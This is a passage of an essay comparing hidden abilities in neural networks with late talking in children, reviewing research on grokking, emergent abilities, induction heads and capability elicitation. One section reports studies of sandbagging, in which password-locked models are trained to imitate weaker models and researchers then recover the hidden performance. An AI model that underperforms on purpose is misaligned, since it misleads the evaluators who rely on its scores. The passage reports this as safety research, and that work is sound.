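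A network can also contain a nearly complete rule that its output doesn't show when many of its training answers are wrong. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained simple networks on addition modulo 113 after replacing up to 80 percent of the training answers with random wrong ones. Training rewarded the networks for reproducing the wrong answers, so memorisation continued to spoil their output on new sums. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit. After this filtering, even a network trained with 80 percent wrong answers got almost every unseen sum right.

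This is much closer to silent competence, since the rule was already there at the end of training. The filter may have helped by cleaning up an imprecise rule, but it took the frequencies from the network itself. Using the filter still required knowing that the rule for modular addition consists of frequencies. Liu and Lu also tried a method that assumed nothing about the task and separated the units that generalise from those that memorise. It improved the network's answers but recovered much less of the hidden ability than the filter did.

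## Do language models acquire abilities abruptly during training?

The networks in the grokking experiments trained on the same small table of examples thousands of times. A language model trains on a vast and varied body of text, most of it about once, and its training does not target any single ability, so its abilities could form differently. An abrupt gain in a language model is also not necessarily grokking, because the model's training loss on some kind of text can itself drop suddenly, whereas in grokking the training loss levels off long before the gain.

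### Ten random starts per size

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues looked for sudden gains in Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints from throughout their training. They used ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The ten models of each size started from different random weights.

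In one task, the model read a string of characters, then the same string without its last character, and had to supply the missing character. In others, it had to complete a word that had already appeared in the prompt, continue a numbered list, or predict which of two people a sentence would name next. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present once the model gave the right continuation the highest probability.

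All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to finish the repeated string. Among the smaller models, some learned it and others of the same size never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the onset also varied widely among models of the same size.

The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this, because a probability can show partial progress. For most of training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, which is less than 1 percent of the full run's 143,000 steps. But the models processed about two billion tokens in that interval, so the change may have been gradual on a finer scale.

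Each task consisted of a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the copying task, the same model mastered them at different times. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy and when to copy separately. A test that averages over many prompts would therefore show a more gradual rise than any one prompt does.

### Curves drawn from one model per size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used many more runs of much smaller networks to study the effect of random starts. They trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, one group of networks handled the longer sums well, another did badly, and few scored in between.

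As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once the successful group became the larger one.

This matters because researchers usually train only one model of each size. Suppose that a model either masters a task or fails it, and that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success. The switch could fall at any of four places, and a second researcher using new random starts might well find it somewhere else. In most of the remaining outcomes, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

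Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. Networks with one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. A group of successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when depth was fixed. This threshold was below the size at which most networks succeeded, so a researcher who trained only one network per size would probably place it too high.

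The two humps also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous score, the network's loss on the worst-predicted piece of each answer, so the networks really did differ in what they had learned.

In an experiment on real language models, researchers made 80 copies of the smallest version of Qwen2.5, which has half a billion weights, and replaced the last attention layer and output layer in each with random weights. They then trained the copies further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. The version with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around 25 percent or above with the same mixture.

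But guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so most of the gap was between copies that produced a valid answer and copies that did not. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning an exam's format than about acquiring knowledge. It also began with trained models, which already had most of what they needed. Still, the distribution of the copies' loss on ordinary text had a single peak, with no sign of the split in their exam scores. Two models that predict text about equally well can thus differ sharply on a particular task, and a small model's failure is weak evidence about whether another will fail, even one of the same size.

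### New attention patterns

Language models of this kind process each piece of text using information from earlier pieces, and attention determines how much each earlier piece contributes. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern, so one head may draw on the previous word while another draws on an earlier use of the same word.

Baherwani and colleagues found that new attention patterns appeared at the same time as the new abilities. In the string task, two of the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly before the onset. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous piece of text and the other on the piece to copy.

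To test whether these patterns mattered, the researchers gave the same prompt to the last checkpoint before the onset and the first one after it. They replaced one head's pattern in the earlier model with the corresponding pattern from the later model, without changing any weights, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head, then replaced the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together, which gave the earlier model most of the later model's performance.

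The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure recovery, which favours a large recovery. The transplanted patterns may also have supplied the ability rather than revealed it. But the experiment shows that the rest of the earlier model could already use the right patterns. That model mostly lacked information about where to attend.

Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on puzzles for which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, each digit of the answer depended on a few digits of a 16-digit row of zeros and ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the right input digits for another answer digit. When each answer digit depended on eight input digits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right digits, it learned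 the puzzle in under 1,000 steps.

Longer inputs also made the flat periods longer, presumably because there were more places to search. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived that, in a simplified transformer, the time needed to form one important attention mechanism grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

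### Induction heads and the grammar of BERT

That mechanism is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had connected with an abrupt change in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, the head makes the model more likely to predict "sat".

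Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) into training. For large models, this was about 1 to 2 percent of the way through. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict what came next. The researchers measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. This means that the typical probability given to the correct token was at most 16 percent higher at the later position before the window, and about 50 percent higher after it.

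The new mechanism made some predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and the models predicted "Potter" less well after acquiring the mechanism than before.

Olsson and colleagues had good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in small models. One-layer models can't normally form these heads and showed no sudden improvement, but they did improve when the researchers altered their design to make the heads possible. Removing the heads from small trained models also took away much of their ability to learn from earlier text. For large models, the researchers showed only that the heads formed around the same time as the improvement, based on about 15 checkpoints per model.

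Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found two abrupt changes during the training of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words. First, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model abruptly got better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Both changes were part of a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and both were still abrupt when measured with continuous scores.

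When Chen and colleagues changed the training to discourage this attention structure, the more complex grammatical abilities did not develop. The structure therefore seems necessary for these abilities, and it appeared shortly before them. However, across models trained from different random starts, the strength of the structure did not correlate with grammatical ability.

### Grammar and familiar phrases

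*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, by Muckatira and colleagues, tested whether newer models get grammar right on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They trained the 60-million-weight model three times with different random starts.

The test items were pairs of slightly different sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers identified the shortest phrase that showed the contrast, in this case "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the model's training text, they put the pair in the exposed group, and otherwise in the unexposed group. An unexposed pair could still involve a grammatical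 rule that appeared many times in the training text with other words.

For each type of grammar, they measured how much later the unexposed group reached 80 percent accuracy than the exposed group. To check whether a random split could produce such a lag, they reassigned the pairs to two groups 1,000 times, keeping the original group sizes. A type of grammar passed if its real lag was longer than nearly all the random ones (*p* < 0.05) in at least two of the three runs.

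Five of the six eligible types passed, with lags of 100 to 900 steps. The five were one test of agreement between words like "this" and their nouns, two tests of agreement between subjects and verbs, irregular past participles, and certain sentences that begin with "there". A second test of words like "this" showed no lag in any run.

The six types came from a collection of 67. Muckatira and colleagues had removed, among others, types that the models learned too early or never learned well. They did not select for a lag at this stage, so the selection did not produce the five successes, but these successes are little evidence of how common such lags are.

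The random splits also don't rule out an effect of word frequency. Phrases that occur word for word in a limited amount of text tend to consist of common words, and models may find sentences with common words easier whether or not they have seen the exact phrase. A better control would compare exposed and unexposed pairs whose words are equally common.

The improvement was fast but not instantaneous. On the test with "this sketch", average accuracy was 17 percent at step 200, 44 percent at step 400, 70 percent at step 500 and 90 percent at step 2,000. A continuous score, the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities, was −2.34, −0.82, +0.23 and +3.12 at the same steps. The model's bias toward the wrong sentence was already weakening while its accuracy was still below chance.

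By the time the unexposed group reached 80 percent, one attention head in the 60-million-weight model also linked the noun far more strongly to the word "this" before it. But size had a different effect than in Pythia. The 35-million-weight model reached 80 percent on unexposed pairs sooner than the 130-million-weight model for most types of grammar. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less room for memorised phrases and so has to find the general pattern sooner. They also trained the largest model at half the learning rate, which could explain its slower progress.

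### Smooth loss, abrupt skills

If abilities arrive abruptly, one might expect the overall loss to fall in steps, yet it usually falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive this smooth fall from the proposal that Schaeffer and colleagues discussed, in which a model learns many separate all-or-nothing skills. They call the skills quanta, rank them from the most to the least used and assume that the share of predictions that need skill number *k* is

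*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^(−(α + 1))

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss from *b* to *a* on the predictions that need it, and that the model learns the most-used skills first. After it has learned *n* skills, its average loss is approximately

*a* + *C* × (*b* − *a*) × *n*^(−α)

where *C* is another constant. This is a smooth curve of the same type that researchers find when they plot language models' loss against size. Each new skill changes the loss abruptly, but only on a small share of the text.

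Michaud and colleagues illustrated this with 500 puzzles. In each one, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a row of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. They made the most common puzzle about 35 percent of the examples and the hundredth most common only about one in 1,800. Networks learned individual puzzles abruptly and at different times, while the average loss fell smoothly. When a network mastered the hundredth puzzle, the average hardly changed. Similarly, someone who watches only a language model's average loss could easily miss when the model acquires a rare skill, including a dangerous one.

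Real text fits the theory less neatly. In Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion weights, the loss on some pieces of text fell sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, but they admit that assuming gradual learning might be simpler. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to lucky random starts. Baherwani and colleagues later followed one of the proposed skills, continuing a numbered list, through training with ten random starts per size. The models that learned it did so abruptly, which gives the theory some support.

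Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes without deciding in advance which skills to test. They grouped training examples whose losses changed at similar times. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, these groups corresponded to the positions of the digits in the answer. The researchers then split each example's loss changes by the direction in which the model's weights had moved, which also revealed when the model learned to carry a digit. They also found interpretable groups in ordinary English. A single example can depend on several such changes, so even its own loss curve may look smooth.

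The theory has weaknesses. It treats skills as independent, although *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from checkpoints that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls as training continues. Researchers still build on it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

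### Evidence from larger models

The models in most of these experiments are tiny compared with those people use in 2026. The largest that Baherwani and colleagues tested has less than 1/400 as many weights as GPT-3, which was released in 2020, and they caution that their tasks were elementary. Zhao and colleagues explain that training many copies of a large model from scratch costs too much, so they took trained Qwen models, randomised only the top layers and trained the copies further.

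Chance may matter less when large models learn easy abilities, since every Pythia model with at least 160 million weights learned to finish the repeated string. It could still matter for abilities that large models can barely learn, as that task was for the smaller ones. Settling this would require studying more than one training run.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou report grokking in OLMoE, an open model with seven billion weights. Using ten evenly spaced checkpoints, they identified when the loss on each training example became low and stable, which they treated as memorisation. They also recorded when the model began to answer each test question correctly and kept doing so. They matched groups of training examples with groups of similar test questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and science. In the mathematics groups they plotted, test performance rose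 sharply some time after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for examples the model memorised later.

Muckatira and colleagues make two criticisms of Li and colleagues' work. Li and colleagues further trained each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so the delay may not come from the original training alone. They also defined grokking by the training loss, without a set of unseen examples to compare it with. A low loss on a passage the model has read at most about once need not mean the model memorised it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can predict such text well by combining what it learned from other passages.

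The way they grouped the questions is also a problem. If a researcher groups all the questions that a model answers reliably from a certain checkpoint onwards, the group's score will rise sharply at that checkpoint even if the model's overall ability is improving steadily. Singletary and colleagues created a similar problem by sorting toddlers by their vocabulary at the last visit. The overall scores in each field don't depend on this grouping, and they also began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many examples, but that is weaker evidence of a link between particular training examples and particular questions.

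Li and colleagues also examined how OLMoE routes text internally. The model sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of examples had levelled off, similar examples increasingly followed the same routes, which suggests that the model kept reorganising how it processed familiar text. In each field, the similarity of the routes correlated with test performance at more than 0.9. But these correlations rest on fewer than ten checkpoints, taken while performance was rising, and almost any quantity that changed steadily over that period would correlate strongly with performance. Neighbouring checkpoints were also about a tenth of the training run apart, so an ability that took that long to develop could still look like a sudden leap.

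## Can a model have an ability that ordinary prompts do not show?

Most studies that follow a model through training date an ability by the first checkpoint that passes a fixed test. That date is too late if the model could already do the task but the test did not reveal it. Researchers have measured such a delay in small image generators, using training pictures they made themselves.

### Small blue circles

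In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles. It had no small blue circles, so to draw one the models had to combine a size and a colour that had never appeared together. A separate network checked the size and colour of what they drew.

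The prompts were numerical. An ordinary prompt for blue might be 0.4 for red, 0.4 for green and 0.6 for blue. An exaggerated prompt might be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, which doubles blue's lead over the other two. In other trials, the researchers added or subtracted the component inside the network that corresponded to a property such as blueness.

With ordinary prompts, the models in some of the five runs drew small blue circles with nearly 100 percent accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while those in other runs never did. With exaggerated prompts or internal interventions, the models consistently succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Before that point, no method worked. An ordinary test would therefore have missed, for about 2,000 steps in some runs and for the rest of training in others, an ability that a small change to the prompt brought out. Testers could not try this with the grokking networks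 because their inputs could not be reworded.

To find out what the models still lacked at 6,000 steps, Park and colleagues replaced the prompt-processing part of earlier checkpoints with the same part from the final checkpoint of a successful run. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same step as the exaggerated ones. This suggests that the rest of the network could already draw small blue circles, and later training mainly connected the prompt to that ability.

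Alternatively, the ability may have been weak rather than hidden. Exaggerated prompts and internal interventions both push harder on the same property. The network's response to "blue" may have grown gradually, so it needed a stronger push at 6,000 steps than at 8,000. Park and colleagues think the transition is real because different methods began to work at the same step, regardless of the random start. Trying many strengths of blue at each checkpoint would be a more direct test.

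The gap was also large in two further experiments. Park and colleagues trained models on coloured circles and triangles but removed the word "red" from half of the prompts for red triangles. When they asked for blue triangles, exaggerated prompts reached 100 percent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. In a model trained on photographs of faces, internal interventions began to produce women with hats, a combination missing from the training data, at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts had not done so after two million.

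Park and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is simple. The properties they studied vary independently, whereas real concepts are often nested or depend on relations between things. Their broader claim, that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly, is a hypothesis.

### Test formats that hold back small models

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for the parts of a test that are hard for a child but unrelated to the ability being tested, such as understanding a complicated instruction. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such demands affect weaker language models more than stronger ones, just as they affect younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion weights on four tasks, each in a more and a less demanding format.

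| Task | More demanding format | Less demanding format | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (*p* = 0.009) |
| Solve a problem with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Not reliably |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability directly | Yes (*p* = 0.005) |
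| Recognise the grammatical sentence | Answer a question about which of two is more correct | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Yes (*p* = 0.046) |

In one problem with a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models strongly favored the tempting answers on such problems, so they did not show the usual improvement with size.

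Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of one model with seven billion weights on the digit patterns and on word prediction. On both tasks, the model performed better earlier in training when the format was less demanding. The point in training at which an ability seems to appear therefore depends on the test format, even when the model and its training are the same.

Guessing could explain part of the result for digit patterns. A model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it, so guessing alone produces a gap between the formats. The grammar test avoids this problem because a guesser gets half the questions right in either format, but its result is the least certain of the three. Word prediction gives the best evidence because Hu and Frank compared the probability of the same word in both formats. The Pythia models were an exception,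 since their gap hardly changed with size on three of the four tasks, possibly because they had trained on much less text.

### How little it takes to raise a score

Step-by-step prompting was an early sign that language models could do much more than their first test scores suggested. Park and colleagues recount that models did poorly on several BIG-Bench tasks until other researchers had them write out their reasoning before answering, which greatly improved results on every task. The prompt contained no answers, but it let the model use its own intermediate steps.

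More recently, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model improves when fine-tuning changes only a few of its weights. Fine-tuning is a little further training on a task. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights produced up to half of the gain from training all of them. Training thousands to tens of thousands produced 95 percent of it. If full fine-tuning raised a score from 40 to 80, for example, half of the gain would bring the score to 60, and 95 percent would bring it to 78.

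If each weight uses 32 bits, 100 weights can store at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is far less than a textbook contains, so most of the knowledge behind the better score must have been in the model already. But some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its new examples. For *n* examples, they calculate

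information absorbed = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ*ₙ*) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first example just before it trains on that example, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second, and so on. *L* is the finished model's average loss on unseen examples. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 6 bits per answer and finish with 1. The first drops to 1 after a single example and stays there for nine more. Its total loss is 15 bits, and it would have been 10 at the final loss throughout, so the model has absorbed 5 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average loss of 3.5 bits, and has absorbed 3,500 − 1,000 = 2,500 bits. The first model probably only needed to learn which of its existing abilities to use. A learner that considers 1,024 rules equally likely has 10 bits of uncertainty, and one example that fits only one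 of the rules removes all of it.

Random labels give a result of about zero, because memorising them does not help with new examples. The measure can mislead if it includes the wording of the answers. A model that has to learn to write "The answer is" before each number will absorb information at first without getting better at arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer. The result also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models should use the same one.

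*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to several families of language models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. Often, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

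Nobody knows how much hidden ability an ordinary model has, but researchers can get around this problem by hiding a known ability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the better performance without the password.

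On coding and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries little information. At explaining mistakes in code, the fine-tuned model still scored well below its level with the password. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a weaker model also recovered less performance, however many solutions the researchers used.

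Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for correct answers without showing them any solutions. This recovered most of the hidden performance on both coding tasks but much less on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it produced few correct solutions to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied larger models, including two whose abilities were hidden in a similar way. Fine-tuning on one correct solution fully restored the hidden performance of both, but changing the prompts did not do so reliably. One of the two underperformed only on a set of computer-security exercises. The password raised its score on those exercises by 13 percentage points, while fine-tuning on one solution raised it by about 35, so the training did more than undo the hiding.

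Fine-tuning sometimes also improved the scores of models that were not hiding any ability. Two gained 10 points, one on difficult science questions and the other on a set of reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues kept the best score from each fine-tuning run, which tends to exaggerate such gains.

Both teams warn that deliberately hidden abilities may be unusually easy to recover. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule about when to answer well, whereas an ability hidden for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern by training small models from scratch with the password in place. Recovery still worked, but it took two to four times as many examples as when they added the password to a finished model.

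### When does a success count?

Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that succeeding reliably under some set of conditions is not enough for a model to have an ability. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it has not added the numbers.

They propose that a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". An output counts as an attempt at addition if that is the best explanation for it, whether or not the model has intentions. Testers can check this by changing the question. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of" should not. The model that always answers 57 fails this test because its answer doesn't change with the numbers.

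This definition separates two effects of better prompting. Worked examples can get a model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. The definition also explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests may leave the ability intact. The model attempts the task less often, but would do as well as before if it tried.

The definition is hard to apply to a model that never attempts a task under any prompt, because nobody can observe how well its attempts go. Harding and Sharadin suggest that having an ability could also require that the model be reasonably likely to take some action that would lead to success. They treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success does not directly show what the old one could do. But if the fine-tuning needed very little computation, they count that as indirect evidence that the old model already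 had the ability.

### Revealing an ability or supplying it

Greenblatt and colleagues exclude prompts that effectively provide the ability. To test whether a model can translate French words, a researcher can fairly ask it to imitate a professional translator, but not give it a French–English dictionary. Many interventions fall between these extremes. Because models can also learn new skills, success after an intervention does not prove that the model already had the ability.

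Testers can check how much information the intervention added, whether the improvement extends to problems whose answers the intervention did not contain, and whether the same intervention fails on a model known to lack the ability. Facilitated communication would have failed the last check because the facilitators were writing the messages.

The exaggerated prompts for small blue circles do well on all three. They added only a stronger request for a colour that the models had seen on large circles, and the models produced a combination found in neither the prompt nor the training pictures. The same prompts failed at earlier checkpoints, so the prompts alone could not have created the images. The case for the transplanted prompt-reading part is a little weaker because that part came from a checkpoint that could already do the task, but it also failed in the earliest checkpoints.

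Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns between checkpoints of a language model, but this is weaker evidence of a hidden ability. Each pattern fits the positions of the words in one prompt, so it cannot show whether the earlier checkpoint would succeed on other prompts.

When fine-tuning on one solution recovers a coding ability, it usually passes the first two checks, because a single program cannot contain everything needed to solve hundreds of different problems. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one area of mathematics recovered hidden performance in others, and that training on coding could help with mathematics.

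But a small amount of information can also teach a model a narrow skill. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on one winning game of noughts and crosses, and most of them, including models that hid nothing, then won nearly every time. Their opponent always responded in the same way, so the models only had to repeat the winning moves. Training on this game did not significantly improve other test results for the model that hid a broad range of abilities, but training that model on a science question did improve its play at noughts and crosses.

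A lack of transfer between tasks does not prove that an intervention created an ability rather than revealed it. Taylor's other model hid its ability only on the security exercises, and fine-tuning on other tasks did not reveal it. A more informative test is whether the model improves on new problems of the same kind that it cannot solve by copying the demonstration.

Finding a suitable comparison model is the main difficulty with fine-tuning. An early checkpoint may lack the ability, but it may also be unable to understand the question or learn from the demonstration, so its failure would prove little. A better comparison is a model with the same design and general training but without the knowledge the task requires. *Bits That Count* reports a link, in controlled experiments, between whether a model had relevant prior knowledge and how little information it needed.

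It is sometimes easy to calculate how much a hint helps. On a question with four options, a hint that rules out two wrong ones raises a guesser's chance from 25 to 50 percent. A model that improves by that much after the hint has shown no knowledge. But advice to check the units in a physics problem would not help a guesser, so any improvement depends on what the model can already do.

Allowing a model extra attempts can also supply answers, if the tester picks out the correct one. Four independent random guesses at a four-option question include the correct answer 68 percent of the time. The higher score reflects the model's own ability only if the model can identify the correct attempt itself, for instance by running a program it has written to see whether it works.

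When a model uses tools, whether it has an ability depends on what testers count as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest including anything that stays the same in every evaluation. By this standard, a model that always has a calculator can count as able to multiply large numbers, even if the network can't do so without it.

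## Do children and networks stay silent for the same reasons?

Children and networks can fail in similar ways for different reasons. A toddler may understand speech but hardly talk, and an image generator may draw small blue circles only when the prompt exaggerates the colour. In either case, something may block the ability from producing a response, the ability may be too weak to produce one, an established habit may override it, or the test may not require it. Weakness has the best evidence in both children and networks. It is also the least like a hidden talent, because a very weak ability has barely formed.

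### A blocked route to speech

The boy Lenneberg described, who understood complex sentences but could never talk, is the clearest case of a blocked route in a child. In *Late-talking kids and “Einstein syndrome”*, Byrnes speculated that his own son had a temporary block of this kind.

The idea came from a computer model of vision by O'Reilly and colleagues, in which each region of the brain's cortex learns patterns in the signals it receives and sends. The model made no progress when the modellers switched on all the connections between regions at once, but it learned when they switched them on one at a time and let the learning settle after each. Byrnes guessed that a real brain might also open its connections in stages, perhaps when learning in a region has slowed down. If so, one region of the boy's brain could learn to compose speech before it was connected to the area that controls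 the mouth, tongue and throat, and he would start to talk once the connection formed.

Some of the boy's behaviour fits this guess. He babbled and could imitate a real cow but could not say "moo", so his difficulty seemed to be with words rather than with making sounds. Byrnes first wrote that the brain handles words and other sounds in different places. When a reader asked for a reference, Byrnes found that the evidence was about hearing these sounds, not producing them, and corrected the post.

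The boy's later history counts against the simplest version of the guess. If a nearly complete language system had lacked only a connection, his speech should have kept improving quickly once the connection formed. Instead, his progress slowed after the burst, and he had an obvious delay at age four. Nobody examined the connections in his brain, so the idea remains untested.

Networks don't face the physical difficulty of speaking, but researchers have deliberately blocked their output, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with password-locked models. In Park and colleagues' image generators, the problem seemed to be with the input, because ordinary prompts didn't trigger the models' ability to draw the picture.

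### Knowledge too weak to act on

A child can pass one test of a piece of knowledge and fail another even if nothing blocks the child from using that knowledge. In *Connectionist models of development*, Munakata and McClelland (2003) explain this with graded representations. In a neural network, the memory of a toy's location is activity spread over many units, and this activity can be strong or weak. Weak activity may be enough for one kind of response but not for another.

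Their main example is a mistake infants make. An adult hides a toy in the same place several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it somewhere else while the infant watches. The infant often still reaches for the old place, but sometimes looks at the new one while reaching.

Munakata reproduced this mismatch between gaze and reach in a network in 1998. She made the network's gaze update more often than its reach, because infants in this experiment can look around much more freely than they can reach. A weak memory of the new place was then enough to direct the gaze, while the reach still went to the old place. Because this difference was built into the network, the simulation shows that graded memories could cause the mismatch, but not that they do so in infants.

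Similarly, speaking may need stronger knowledge than understanding. To understand "ball", a child has to recognise the sound and recall what it refers to. To say it, the child has to retrieve the whole sound pattern without hearing it first, and then pronounce it. This would explain why babies glance at a named picture months before they can name it.

Plunkett, Sinha and colleagues showed in 1992 that such a gap can arise in a simple network. They trained it on pictures and their labels, then tested understanding by giving it a label and production by giving it a picture. The network understood labels before it could produce them, and the number it produced grew slowly at first and then faster. The researchers wanted to reproduce these general patterns in children's early vocabulary and did not fit the network to particular children's records. If children learn in a similar way, they should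 understand words before they can say them, even when they have no obstacle to speaking.

*Beyond modeling abstractions* (Sims, Schilling and Colunga, 2013) describes a later model by McMurray, Horst and Samuelson in which understanding also came first. The model learned to link words with objects without correction, even when several objects were present with each word.

Language models also commonly have weak abilities. The right answer can become more probable while the model's top guess is still wrong. A weak ability may even explain Park and colleagues' results, if the exaggerated prompts only amplified it.

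### An old habit that wins

Three-year-olds who have been sorting cards by colour often keep doing so after an adult repeatedly asks them to sort by shape. Yet they answer correctly when the adult asks where the trucks go in the shape game. Similarly, six-year-olds who begin by judging a speaker's emotion from the words continue to do so after an adult asks them to go by the tone of voice.

Morton and Munakata (2002), in *Active versus latent representations*, simulated this with networks that had two kinds of memory. Earlier sorting left a lasting bias in the connection weights, while continuing activity in the network maintained the new rule. The networks repeated the old response when the active memory was too weak to overcome the bias. Munakata and McClelland explain that a question about trucks creates no conflict, so a weak memory of the new rule is enough to answer it. A card showing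 a red truck brings the two rules into conflict, so the memory of the new rule has to be stronger to determine the response.

This account may also explain why children master similar tasks at different ages. A child needs a stronger memory of the rule when the task provokes a stronger habit.

In grokking, too, memorised answers can outweigh a developing rule. But both are stored in the network's weights, and thousands of further passes through the data determine which prevails. The child has only just heard the new rule and has to keep it in mind. A closer parallel to the child is a language model whose prompt contains an instruction that conflicts with a habit from its training.

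Late talking is harder to explain this way, because a late talker mostly says nothing, while the children in the sorting game do the wrong thing. There is evidence against treating gestures as the competing habit. Byrnes's son communicated well with gestures and so had less need for words, but Byrnes thought that he was trying to talk. The Italian study also found that late talkers were more likely than other children to be weak in gesture.

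### A test that does not call for the ability

Three-year-olds admitted ignorance far more often in the experiment where a partner needed the answer than in earlier studies. Similarly, some language models do much better after a few worked examples. In such cases, the usual test may not bring out an ability the child or model already has.

A child or network may stay silent because nobody has given it the right prompt. This can explain why a toddler does badly on a comprehension test, for instance by ignoring a request to point. It does not explain why a child hardly speaks for months at home, where people talk to the child every day and are delighted by each new word. It is a more serious possibility for language models, because they do nothing without a prompt and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. It does not apply to the small grokking networks, whose input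 is always a pair of numbers.

### Simulated late talkers

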